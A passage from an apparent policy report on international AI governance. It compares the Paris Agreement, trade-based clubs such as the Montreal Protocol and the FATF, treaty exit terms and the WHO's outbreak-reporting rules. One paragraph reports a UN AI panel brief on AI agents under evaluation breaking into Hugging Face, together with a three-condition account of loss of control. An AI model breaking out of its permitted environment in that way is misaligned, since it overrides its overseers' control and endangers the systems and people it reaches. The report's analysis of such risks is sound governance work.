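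It is harder to say how much of the early improvement the agreement caused. Niklas Höhne, a climate policy researcher whose institute helps run Climate Action Tracker, said that Paris had set off reforms that "would simply not have happened without it". He did not estimate what would have happened otherwise, and there are other explanations. Scripps News' *UN report calls out US emissions* (2026) notes that renewable capacity has grown three times as fast as forecasters expected in 2015, and solar power seven times as fast. Some of the drop in projected warming therefore comes from correcting forecasts that underestimated solar power. Government support had been lowering the price of solar panels since well before Paris, in Germany from 2000 and later in China. Energy security also mattered. NPR's *United Nations report highlights significant increase in U.S. climate pollution* (2026) attributes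 the European Union's investment in renewables partly to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. UNEP attributed a third of the 0.3-degree improvement in its 2025 report to changes in method.

Paris probably contributed to the improvement, since targets for 2030 gave investors a reason to expect demand for clean power. But the whole improvement is less than a degree, cheap solar panels also contributed, and nobody has a good measurement of how much was due to each.

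### Do pledges only record what states meant to do anyway?

Critics of pledge and review say, with good evidence, that a government free to choose its own target will choose one it would have met anyway. Nation Thailand's *UN warns world failing to curb global warming* (2025) reports that Russia and Turkey submitted pledges that looked less ambitious than their existing energy policies, and that analysts thought China could easily achieve its promised emissions cut of at least 7 per cent by 2035. Other governments have little incentive to complain because, as Harvard International Review points out, a state that criticises its neighbour's failure draws attention to its own.

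The best reply to the critics is that states would be on course to meet their pledges if they had merely written down their existing plans. UNEP found in 2025 that the G20 countries together were not on track for their 2030 targets, so at least some of them had promised more than they were doing. This defence is awkward because it relies on broken promises, the largest of them American. The gap between pledges and policies narrowed in UNEP's 2026 report mainly because the report no longer counted the abandoned US pledge.

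A promise that exceeds current policy can still change that policy if somebody at home can use it. In March 2021 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled part of the country's climate law, which rested on the Paris temperature goal, unconstitutional because it left too much of the emissions cuts until after 2030. Within months parliament had raised the 2030 target from a 55 per cent cut to 65 per cent, measured from 1990. This seems the strongest argument for pledges, but it also shows their limit, since it needs independent courts and a government that obeys them. Nobody in Moscow could bring the same case against Russia's pledge, though foreigners can see that the pledge is feeble because Russia had to publish a number.

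### The American exits

The United States is the only country to have left the Paris Agreement, and it has done so twice. President Trump first took it out in November 2020. President Biden rejoined in February 2021 and promised to cut emissions from 2005 levels by 50 to 52 per cent by 2030, and later by at least 61 per cent by 2035. Trump's second administration gave notice again on 27 January 2025, and the United Nations' *C.N.71.2025.TREATIES-XXVII.7.d* (2025) records that the exit took effect on 27 January 2026. The administration has also given notice to leave the 1992 convention under which the Paris Agreement was adopted, effective 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' *C.N.102.2026.TREATIES-XXVII.7* (2026).

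No other country has followed the United States out of the Paris agreement, although a simple model of a race to the bottom predicts that others would. The Independent's *Trump officially pulls US out of landmark Paris climate agreement* (2026) lists Iran, Libya and Yemen as the only other countries outside it, and none of them was ever a party. Even Argentina has stayed under President Javier Milei, an ally of Trump's, according to The Brussels Times' *US leaves Paris climate agreement again, despite being world's 2nd largest emitter* (2026). When the United States stopped paying its share of the climate convention's core budget, about 20 per cent, the philanthropist Michael Bloomberg covered it, according to Sengupta's *What is the UNFCCC and why is the US pulling out?* In June 2026 China, the EU and Canada hosted a climate meeting in Brussels, where the Chinese environment minister, Huang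 Runqiu, said the absence of some countries would not slow the work, the Thai news agency InfoQuest reported.

When an agreement has no penalty, though, a country that wants to do less can do so and remain a member. Johan Rockström, who directs a climate research institute in Potsdam, told the Associated Press that other nations ease off when the largest historical polluter does little (reported in Los Angeles Times' *U.S. is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026)). The evidence on this is mixed. A Climate Action Tracker analyst named Canada and New Zealand alongside the United States as countries that have rolled back climate policies. But UNEP found that every major economy except the United States either cut its emissions in 2025 or slowed their growth. American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes, 70 per cent of the combined increase in all the countries where emissions went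 up. UNEP's lead author, Anne Olhoff, expects the American reversal to add about a tenth of a degree to warming by 2100.

The November 2026 summit in Antalya, which the United States did not attend, was a worse sign. It ran almost 50 hours over and ended without an overall agreement. Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) reports that the EU, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others rejected a draft that left out fossil fuels. Saudi Arabia and Russia objected to a separate decision on cutting emissions, according to Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026). Near-universal membership is a drawback here because these summits decide by consensus, so a few members can block everyone else.

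Advocates can fairly answer that the treaty process survived. Daily Sabah's *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B* (2026) reports that the parties still adopted 46 decisions on matters such as finance and carbon markets. The next round of targets doesn't need a summit text either, because the treaty already requires parties to file them.

### What an AI version would contain

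Ana Palacio, a former Spanish foreign minister, set out one version of this case in *AI needs its own Paris Agreement* (Pearls and Irritations, 2026). Palacio borrows the Paris Agreement's voluntary commitments, regular updates, measurement and broad membership. The AI agreement would set common definitions of frontier models and thresholds above which a model gets closer scrutiny. Members would require companies to report incidents, protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and submit dangerous systems to independent testing. Technical bodies would regularly review and strengthen these rules.

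Palacio also wants political bodies "capable of imposing consequences when commitments are ignored", which Paris lacks. Palacio argues that nuclear treaties rely on inspection because their members distrust each other, and that the United States and China distrust each other over AI in the same way. Such powers would make an agreement stronger in principle but harder to reach. Canada's withdrawal from Kyoto shows the risk of adding penalties to a treaty that states can leave.

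Other writers who compare AI to climate are more doubtful. Harvard International Review says most experts who make the comparison recommend a scientific body for AI rather than a treaty, though it sees some value in a wide agreement as a symbol that rivals can still cooperate. Perlo thinks the Paris Agreement is a poor model because it took 21 years of annual conferences to produce "a meager pact" with non-binding targets. Perlo proposes that governments draft binding rules now and keep them ready for when severe AI risks become concrete.

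Part of the Paris design already exists for AI. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments each chose their own risk limits. These amount to pledges, but there is no review, no common reporting format and no stocktake to compare the results. The proposed Manchester Compact would add independent checks, but its four guardrails are the same for everybody and include no national targets that could rise over time.

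The advocates' hardest problem is finding something for a review to measure. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, so UNEP can add up every country's pledge, estimate the resulting warming and calculate how far it is from the goal. If thirty governments each promise to test AI models before release, no formula can convert those promises into a level of risk.

The easiest substitute would be to count precautions. Japan, for example, could promise that by 2028 outside evaluators would test every frontier model before its release there, and that developers would report serious incidents within three days. It could then publish the share of models tested and the average reporting delay, and other countries could compare those figures with their own. But a government could reach 100 per cent with a weak test, just as Russia could meet a weak climate target.

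Computing power is closer to a tonne of emissions, because it is a physical quantity. The EU's AI Act already uses it, presuming that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. But developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing. A limit on computing power would also fall almost entirely on two countries. The UN's scientific panel on AI found that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known clusters and China 15 per cent, as The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) reports.

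A limit on what models can do, such as breaking into a defended network without help, would come nearest to the actual danger. But it depends on tests that governments trust, and the same panel called evaluation methods "underdeveloped", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act* (2026). For now, a target based on counting precautions looks like the only kind that many states could adopt quickly. A stocktake built on it could show which states had kept their promises, but not how far those promises fell short of safety. Showing that shortfall is the most useful thing UNEP's figures do for the climate.

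The cycle would also have to be shorter than five years. A five-year cycle that began at Bletchley Park in November 2023 would not reach its first stocktake until late 2028, after several generations of frontier models had been released and replaced.

### Shared scientific assessment

Pledge and review also needs a common account of the problem, so that governments argue about what to do rather than about the facts. For climate, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies founded in 1988, provides this account. Every five to seven years, volunteer scientists review published research and write an assessment in three main volumes, covering the physical science, the effects of climate change and ways to cut emissions. The IPCC does no research of its own. Outside experts and governments comment on the drafts. For the 2021 volume on physical science, 234 authors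 drew on more than 14,000 papers and dealt with about 78,000 comments.

Government delegates then go through the summary for policymakers line by line and must all accept each sentence. The scientists can refuse wording that their chapters don't support. The process is slow and tends to produce cautious prose, but a government that has approved a sentence finds it hard to dispute it at the next summit. According to Resources, the United States gave up its say over these summaries when it announced in January 2026 that it would leave the IPCC. The slow process can also make assessments late. National Herald's *World must cut emissions by 18 pc by 2030* (2026) reports that governments have not settled when the next assessment will appear, and that it may come too late for the 2028 stocktake.

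AI has had a counterpart since the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members come from 37 countries and serve three-year terms independently of governments and companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate, co-chair it. The Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

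The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026, days before governments met in Geneva for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The report's central warning is that safeguards are not keeping pace with what AI systems can do. The panel also describes a dilemma for policymakers, who need evidence before they act but may get it too late. Ressa told reporters that the members had included only findings with broad scientific consensus.

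On 21 September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI followed with *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), a brief on that summer's break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating. In it, Bengio names three conditions for losing control of a system: a goal its makers did not intend, the ability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allows it to do so. All three were present, he said, "in a real system, not a laboratory". The panel's more immediate lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it warned against taking that uncertainty as reassurance.

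The IPCC could hardly have produced such a brief within a few months of the event. The AI panel is quicker partly because governments do not approve its text, but this also makes the text easier for them to ignore. The panel's independence is already in dispute. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose technology it assesses. The next annual report is due in time for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

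## The case for a smaller group that restricts trade with outsiders

Under pledge and review, a state can promise very little and lose nothing by it. Advocates of a club want to change that. A club is a group of states that makes joining worthwhile by giving members benefits or by penalizing outsiders, usually by restricting trade with them. It can start without the largest states and still write strict rules. Each government outside then has to weigh the burden of the rules against what it would lose by staying out.

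### Why treaties without penalties stay small or shallow

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett asked how many countries would stay in a treaty that no court or police force enforces. Such a treaty lasts only if no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining.

A simple version of Barrett's model gives a bleak result. Suppose there are 100 identical countries, and each unit of pollution that any country cuts gives all 100 of them 1 point each. A country loses q²/2 points by cutting q units. A country acting alone cuts only 1 unit, because it would lose 1.5 points by cutting a second and gain only 1. Treaty members also count the benefits to each other, so each member of a treaty with k members cuts k units.

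| Members of the treaty | Total units cut, all countries | A member's score | Its score if it quits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 102 | 100 | 99.5 |
| 3 | 106 | 101.5 | 101.5 |
| 4 | 112 | 104 | 105.5 |
| 10 | 190 | 140 | 171.5 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 9,801.5 |

The only loss to a country that quits the treaty is that the remaining members cut emissions less. With three members, this loss equals what the country saves by quitting, and with four or more it is smaller. A country in a treaty with k members stays only if k²/2 ≥ (k−1)² + 1/2, which simplifies to (k−1)(k−3) ≤ 0. The treaty can therefore never hold more than three members, however many countries there are in the world.

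Under other assumptions, Barrett found that larger treaties could last, but mainly where full cooperation would have achieved little more than each country acting alone. Barrett later described a choice between a narrow but deep treaty and a broad but shallow one. The Paris Agreement, whose members set their own targets, is broad.

The threat in this model is also poorly targeted, because members who relax their own emissions cuts hurt each other as well as the country that left. A trade restriction falls mostly on that country.

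### Nordhaus's climate club

The economist William Nordhaus tested that idea in *Climate Clubs* (2015). His model divides the world into 15 regions. Club members all charge at least an agreed price for emitting carbon dioxide and put the same percentage tariff on everything they import from non-members. A region joins if the tariffs would cost it more than the carbon price.

Nordhaus found that without a tariff, the only stable club was one that barely cut emissions. At a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of about 2 per cent was enough to bring in nearly every region. At $50 a tonne, the tariff had to be around 5 per cent. At $100, even the highest tariff tried, 10 per cent, did not bring in every region.

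The tariff covers all goods because a charge on only the carbon in traded goods would be hard to calculate and too small to matter. The results assume that outsiders don't retaliate with tariffs, which seems optimistic after recent trade wars.

The model is useful for AI because it links how much the rules demand to how large the penalty for staying out must be. A duty to let outside testers examine an AI model for a few weeks resembles the $25 carbon price, and modest trade penalties might secure it. A limit on how fast companies may improve their models is more like the $100 price or a much higher one. A government that expects AI to decide which country dominates the century will not accept such a limit to avoid a 2 per cent tariff.

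### The Montreal Protocol

The club advocates' favourite example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The main ones were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed on the first day, and the rich members agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999.

From 1990, members of the Montreal Protocol could not import CFCs from countries outside it, and from 1993 they could not export CFCs to them. Bans on products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners, followed. A country that had not joined could still trade if it showed that it kept the rules, so the penalty depended on a country's conduct rather than its membership.

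Poorer states had contributed little to the damage and did not want to pay for repairing it. The protocol gave them ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 members set up a Multilateral Fund to cover their added costs. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. Rich states have since paid more than $4 billion into the fund.

Members can also tighten the rules quickly. Panels of scientists and engineers report at least every four years, and a two-thirds vote can then speed up the timetable for any chemical that the protocol already covers. The new dates bind all members without further ratification, though adding a new chemical takes an amendment that each state must ratify. In 1990 members changed the 50 per cent cut to a complete phase-out by 2000, and two years later they brought the date forward to 1996.

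A committee of ten members handles breaches of the Montreal Protocol, and a state can report itself. Members usually offer help before they punish, but they can suspend a state's rights under the protocol, including its right to trade. Russia admitted in 1995 that it could not meet the 1996 deadline for ending CFC production. The other members restricted its CFC exports and found money to convert its factories, and Russia stopped production in 2000.

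Every member of the United Nations has since joined the Montreal Protocol, and the world has phased out about 99 per cent of the chemicals the treaty controls. The 2022 scientific assessment projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica.

Trade penalties deserve only part of the credit for the Montreal Protocol's success. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it well over $1 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, even if no other country took part. The United States therefore needed no threat of penalties to act. The trade bans probably mattered more to exporters with less to gain from the cuts. The usual example is South Korea, which sold goods containing CFCs and joined in 1992. Members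 hardly ever had to apply the bans because the countries they were aimed at joined. An effective threat could explain this, but so could cheap substitutes for CFCs.

### The CFC-11 emissions of 2018

A breach tested the protocol thirty years after it was signed. Members had reported producing almost no CFC-11, a gas used mainly to make insulating foam, since 2010. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported in *Nature* that its concentration in the air was still falling, but only half as fast as before 2012. They calculated that someone had been releasing about 13,000 extra tonnes a year, an increase of a quarter. The gas had also become more concentrated in the northern hemisphere relative to the southern, which pointed to a northern source, probably in eastern Asia.

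The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted Chinese foam makers, and 18 companies admitted using CFC-11. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used readings from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace 40 to 60 per cent of the increase in emissions to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. The Chinese government inspected factories and prosecuted offenders. By 2019 world emissions had fallen to about 52,000 tonnes, close to their level before the increase.

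In terms of the detection formula, the cheats had about five rounds before anyone noticed, and the response then took a year or two. The case shows that measurement worked, but it is weaker evidence for trade penalties, which members never used against China. Scientists who were already sampling the air found the breach, and the Chinese government, publicly embarrassed, enforced its own law. The possibility of losing trading rights may have encouraged it. Nobody has traced the whole increase, partly because large regions have no monitoring station nearby. Hidden work on an AI model doesn't release a gas that scientists can detect, so a club for AI would need another way to find cheats.

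### The Financial Action Task Force

Banking has a club that works without sensors, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. It began in 1989 with a short paragraph in a declaration by the G7, a group of rich democracies. Wagman, whose proposed pact between the United States and China came up earlier, argued in Fortune (2026) that finance is a better model for AI than nuclear weapons. Governments ran the nuclear programmes at identifiable sites. Private companies build advanced AI on commercial infrastructure, much as private banks move money, and they compete as hard as banks do.

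Experts from member states of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) review a country's laws and regulators against forty recommendations, and the FATF publishes the results. It does not send inspectors into banks. A country with serious gaps that promises to fix them goes on a "grey list". The worst cases go on a "black list", which in recent years has held only North Korea, Iran and Myanmar.

The pressure on a listed country then comes from banks. As Trager (2026) explains in *Foreign Affairs*, a bank that mishandles a high-risk customer can face fines in the billions and lose the partner banks it needs to clear payments in dollars. Many banks therefore find it easier to stop doing business in a listed country. In a 2021 paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduces the flow of foreign capital into a country by 7.6 per cent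 of its GDP on average. The FATF has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have promised to follow its standards.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has done much more to get laws passed than to reduce crime. In 2013 it began to grade whether a country's system worked as well as whether the right laws existed, because too many governments had passed good laws and neglected them. Ronald Pol, a researcher in New Zealand, estimated in 2020 that global anti-money-laundering policy affects less than 0.1 per cent of criminal finances. The estimate is rough because the money is hidden, but it suggests a risk for any group that copies the model, which is that governments can satisfy reviewers without doing much about the underlying problem.

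### Trager's standards body for AI

Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposed an AI body on this pattern in December 2026. The proposal grew out of earlier work by Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023), who also drew on the UN agencies that set rules for aviation and shipping. Trager thinks there is little hope of a binding treaty on the pace of AI at present, and that governments could set up a standards body within months. It would work like this:

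1. Willing governments create the body with a declaration at a summit or a meeting of ministers, as the G7 did with the FATF.
2. Members agree on safety standards. They might ban models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure, and require outside evaluation of frontier models. They might also allow AI systems to develop their own successors only under strict supervision and with a way to stop the process.
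3. Each member writes the standards into its own law, and its own regulators enforce them on companies.
4. The body reviews these laws, certifies the countries that meet the standards and names those that don't. Laws are public, so it could check whether the United States requires companies to report incidents without sending anybody to California.
5. Members can refuse AI products whose supply chains run through badly regulated countries. They can also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips, cloud computing or the most capable models.
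6. The body revises its standards after new incidents. The FATF adopted rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001.

A Bulgarian summary of the article, *"Сив списък" за AI като при прането на пари*, also describes rewards for countries that comply, which would get access to advanced models, computing power and trade deals. Companies that rent out computing power would look for breaches among their customers and report them, as banks report suspicious payments. Because every member would impose the same duty, these companies would not have to worry about losing customers to less strict competitors, at least inside the club.

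The suppliers that Trager names hold positions that others would need years to copy:

| Supplier | What it could withhold | Why buyers cannot easily go elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon | ASML is the only maker of the most advanced type |
| Germany | Precision optics | Zeiss makes the mirrors inside ASML's machines |
| South Korea | Memory | Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the fast memory that AI chips need |
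| Japan, Taiwan | Materials for making chips | Japanese firms dominate the light-sensitive coatings, and Taiwan has much of the industry's expertise |

Refusing to sell is expensive for the seller. China accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024, mostly of older machines. Each supplier would like the others to enforce the limits while it goes on exporting, so the club has a free-rider problem of its own. To address this, Trager and colleagues suggest in the 2023 version that a country should have to apply the import and export limits itself to be certified. If the Dutch government kept allowing sales to a listed country, it would then risk losing its own access to the club's chips and models. The FATF similarly grades countries partly on how their banks treat customers from listed countries.

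Others have proposed bodies with much the same design. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, favours peer review of national regulators and expects investors to avoid countries that fail the review. It wants governments to pay most of the costs and companies to pay a smaller share according to their market value, because a body that depended on AI companies for its budget would soon lose its authority.

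### Leaving the club

A treaty that states cannot leave frightens them off, but if leaving is easy the treaty hardly restrains anyone. In Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, the author compares how past treaties handled this, with a cap on the computing power that a developer may use to train a model in mind. The main terms varied a good deal:

| Treaty | Notice a state must give | Conditions | Who has left |
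|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | 2 years | None, after about 14 years | Japan, which gave notice in 1934 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | 6 months | "Extraordinary events" that threaten supreme interests | United States, 2002 |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 1 year | None, after the first 4 years | Nobody |
| START, on nuclear arms, 1991 | 6 months | "Extraordinary events", as above | Nobody |
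| Paris Agreement, 2015 | 1 year | None, after the first 3 years | United States, twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | 12 months | "Extraordinary events"; no exit during a war | Nobody |

The condition about extraordinary events is weaker than it sounds, because the departing state decides whether it applies. Other members may dispute that decision, as many governments still do with North Korea's 2003 withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but their refusal to recognise the withdrawal did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons.

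Finke proposes a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out what evidence of safety should allow members to raise the cap. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A member could leave early because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

The four-month period addresses the worry that a country outside the agreement might buy enough chips to catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would have time to respond before the newcomer could use its own. Four months is short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau examined in 2010. Finke would drop the exit clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

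A drawback of a fixed end date is that developers know in advance when the agreement could lapse. Finke expects that developers who think the members will not renew it would spend its final months preparing to race. A rule that extended the agreement automatically unless members voted to end it would reduce this problem somewhat.

None of the treaties in the table fines a state for leaving by the proper procedure, and Finke expects damage to reputation to be the main consequence of breaking an AI agreement. A club that restricts trade with outsiders handles withdrawal better. Canada escaped its Kyoto penalty by withdrawing, but a country that withdraws from the Montreal Protocol becomes a non-member after a year, and the trade bans then apply to it without anyone having to collect a fine. The equivalent in an AI club would be losing certified status, and with it access to chips and cloud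 services, when the notice period ended.

### Would the United States and China join?

A club without either the United States or China would include very little frontier development. Even the European Union has only about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026).

Trager expects the United States and China to join if their suppliers and customers do. Membership would make it easier for them to sell their technology abroad. Each would also get a permanent seat in a core group that decides by consensus, but neither would be exempt from the rules. Both already belong to the FATF, which the United States helped to found, and to the Montreal Protocol. There are also some signs of interest. Il Giornale's *Il freno d’emergenza dell’Ia* reports that at a summit in Shenzhen, President Trump rejected global rules and soon afterwards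 spoke of common guardrails with China.

The weak point is that suppliers would have to put pressure on the United States. Trager's suppliers are mostly American allies, and several depend on the United States for defence. ASML's most advanced machines contain light sources made in San Diego, so Washington can block the machines' export and has used that power to keep them out of China. It is hard to imagine Taiwan refusing to ship chips to American companies because Congress had not passed a law on incident reporting.

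A threat to withhold the best lithography machines would not sway China, which already lacks them, but an offer to sell them would be attractive. Hindustan Times' *China fears being caught in the crossfire of American politics* reports that China cannot make enough advanced chips and that analysts there admit in private how much its AI companies rely on American ones. But American policy aims to deny China those chips. *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (Chen and Tozzi, 2026) urges Washington to rally the same suppliers to keep such equipment from China because of its military ambitions. In November the Commerce Department tightened its controls again, which *The Gulf Is America's Next AI Security Test* (Dent, 2026) calls the most serious effort yet to close the loopholes.

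A club that still denies China chips after it meets the standards gives Beijing no reason to meet them, but Washington will object if suppliers must sell to any certified country. Trager's plan needs to resolve this conflict, most likely through a compromise in which certified countries get cloud access or somewhat older chips under supervision. China can also retaliate. When Trump raised tariffs in 2025, China threatened to stop exporting rare-earth elements, which many electronic products need, and he lowered the tariffs.

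Trager thinks the club would be worth having even without the United States and China, because their companies would follow its rules to keep customers in Europe, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf. That seems right for products on sale, but the club would have much less influence over models that a company keeps to itself. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, by Trager, Kreps and Harack, covers only civilian systems, and Trager acknowledges that a standards body could not stop a secret government programme without chip tracking and on-site inspections.

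### Rival blocs

Nordhaus's model has only one club. With two, a country that one club shuts out can trade with the other, so the penalty for staying out shrinks. This could easily happen with AI, since China and 28 other countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in July. Perfil's *El lastre geopolítico de la gobernanza de la IA* (2026) describes that organisation and the American limits on chips and models as both deepening the same rivalry. In South America, Brazil has joined the Chinese-led initiative while Argentina has aligned itself with an American one, a split that Cadena 3's *El cuidado de la red internet y el desarrollo de la IA* laments. Mathias Risse of Harvard points out that countries outside the blocs lose something whichever way they lean.

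Some American writers already treat AI governance as a contest. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, see Beijing's diplomacy at the United Nations as a threat. Beijing would see a body that excluded China in the same way. Palacio, the former Spanish minister who wants a Paris Agreement for AI, warned in *Pearls and Irritations* that a framework presented as an alliance against China would lack legitimacy.

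The FATF avoided a split by admitting rivals, but this weakened its enforcement. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023, after the invasion of Ukraine, but through 2025 it had not agreed to Ukraine's requests to put Russia on one of its lists. Permanent seats for Washington and Beijing in a group that works by consensus would let each of them block its own listing. The alternative is a small founding group with a rule like the Montreal Protocol's, which lets any country that meets the standards trade even if it has not joined. Such a rule would make it harder to call the group a bloc, but it would again conflict with American chip policy.

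### Open-weight models

Members of the Montreal Protocol could stop a shipment of refrigerators at the border, but customs officers cannot stop an open-weight model, which is a file that its developer has published for anyone to download. If a listed country's companies publish a strong model, people in member states will have it within hours. Members could still forbid their banks, hospitals and government suppliers to use it, which would restrict large organisations but not criminals.

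A club that refuses to sell its best models to outsiders also deprives them of less if they can download a free one that is nearly as good. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American developers' published ideas, proven methods, model outputs and stolen secrets. On that estimate, blocking all of these channels would set an outsider back by about seven months, and a trade rule would block only some of them.

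Restricting trade in chips works better than restricting trade in models, because anyone can copy a model, but training a new one or running thousands of copies at once takes a great deal of hardware. A club should therefore expect its trade limits to slow the building of frontier models and large-scale use, but to do little to stop one person from using a downloaded model to cause harm. To address that risk, the standards would have to apply before a model is released, in the country where its developer works.

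### Who pays when a country is listed

Financial blacklists often harm people who have laundered no money. In 2015 a Californian bank that handled most money transfers from the United States to Somalia closed the transfer companies' accounts because the small profit no longer justified the risk under anti-money-laundering rules. Somali families relied on those transfers for food and school fees.

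Powerful countries have faced lighter consequences. In 2016, FATF reviewers gave the United States the lowest grade on four of the forty recommendations, including the one on identifying the real owners of companies, but the country never appeared on either list. In October 2024, after years of complaints, the FATF changed its criteria to focus on richer countries and normally leave the poorest off the list unless they posed a serious risk.

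An AI list could repeat the early pattern. Suppose reviewers found that Kenya had no law on testing frontier models. Kenya has no frontier developers, so the gap would endanger nobody, but cloud companies might still restrict their services there, and a Nairobi hospital could lose the software it uses to read X-rays. Reviews should cover only countries that host frontier developers or very large data centres, and penalties should restrict only what those developers need. Poorer countries that build such centres would need help paying to regulate them, like the help they got from the ozone fund. The first reviews would then cover the United States and China, the two countries best able to ignore a bad result.

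## The case for starting with shared warnings, as in pandemics

A pact to share warnings would require much less of the United States and China than a club with reviews and trade penalties. Each government would promise to tell the others quickly when something dangerous happened on its territory. People who favour starting there argue that two rivals can refuse every limit on a technology and still both want to hear about an accident before it reaches them. The promise imposes little burden in ordinary times, since no company has to slow down and no inspector has to visit. Cheating would also do less damage than it would under a limit. A government that keeps a limit on AI development while its rival secretly breaks it may fall behind for good, but if the rival hides an accident, the government is about as badly informed as it would have been without a pact.

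The September 2026 call signed by twenty leaders and the British plan for a Manchester Compact both propose quick reporting of AI incidents. The oldest working precedent is in public health. Governments that agree on little else, including those of the United States, Russia, China and Iran, accepted a legal duty to notify the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, of dangerous outbreaks. But a warning mostly helps the countries that receive it, and it can be very expensive for the country that gives it.

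### Which outbreaks states must report

The International Health Regulations took their present form in 2005, came into force in June 2007 and cover 196 countries. The older version required reports of only three diseases: cholera, plague and yellow fever. China therefore had no duty to report SARS, a new respiratory illness, when it appeared in Guangdong province in November 2002. WHO received the first official report on 11 February 2003. The virus infected about 8,000 people in nearly thirty countries and killed almost 800 of them.

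Health ministers responded by writing rules that cover any serious event, whatever its cause. The text, which governments amended in 2024, is in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024). It works in this order:

1. Local health workers pass on reports of unusual illness, and national officials assess the urgent ones within 48 hours.
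2. The officials check the event against a flow chart in Annex 2. A government must always report a case of smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, SARS or human influenza of a new subtype.
3. For anything else, the officials answer four questions. Is the public health impact serious? Is the event unusual or unexpected? Is there a significant risk of international spread? Is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions? If at least two answers are yes, the government must report.
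4. The national focal point, an office that WHO can reach at any hour, notifies WHO within 24 hours of the assessment and keeps sending case numbers and laboratory results.
5. WHO's Director-General decides, after hearing a committee of experts, whether the event is a public health emergency of international concern, the formal alarm that brings advice to every country.

Suppose a hospital in Lima admits twenty people with an unexplained pneumonia and half of them die. Peru must report the event because it is serious and unusual, even if nobody knows the cause or whether it can spread abroad. Because of the question about restrictions, a country that expects others to close their borders to it is more likely to have to report, even though the report can prompt those closures.

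WHO may use news stories, doctors' messages or reports from other countries without waiting for the government concerned to come forward. It asks that government to verify the information, and the government has 24 hours to reply and hand over what it knows. WHO has said that more than 60 per cent of its first reports of outbreaks come from unofficial sources. In return for official reports, it generally keeps the details from other states until it declares an emergency, confirms that the disease has spread abroad or finds that local control is likely to fail.

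The weakest part of the 24-hour rule is when the clock starts. Under the UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*, British officials notify WHO of a listed disease within 24 hours of confirming it, once the health ministry has signed off. A government that wants more time can take longer to confirm. Any rule that timed an AI company's report from the end of its own investigation would have the same weakness. Countries face no fines or trade penalties for reporting late, and a dispute goes to arbitration only if both sides agree.

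### The 2024 amendments

The World Health Assembly, WHO's annual meeting of governments, amended the Regulations on 1 June 2024. The changes took effect for most countries on 19 September 2025. Phelan and Gostin (2025), in *The International Health Regulations (Fourth Edition)*, call them the most significant reform since the revision that followed SARS.

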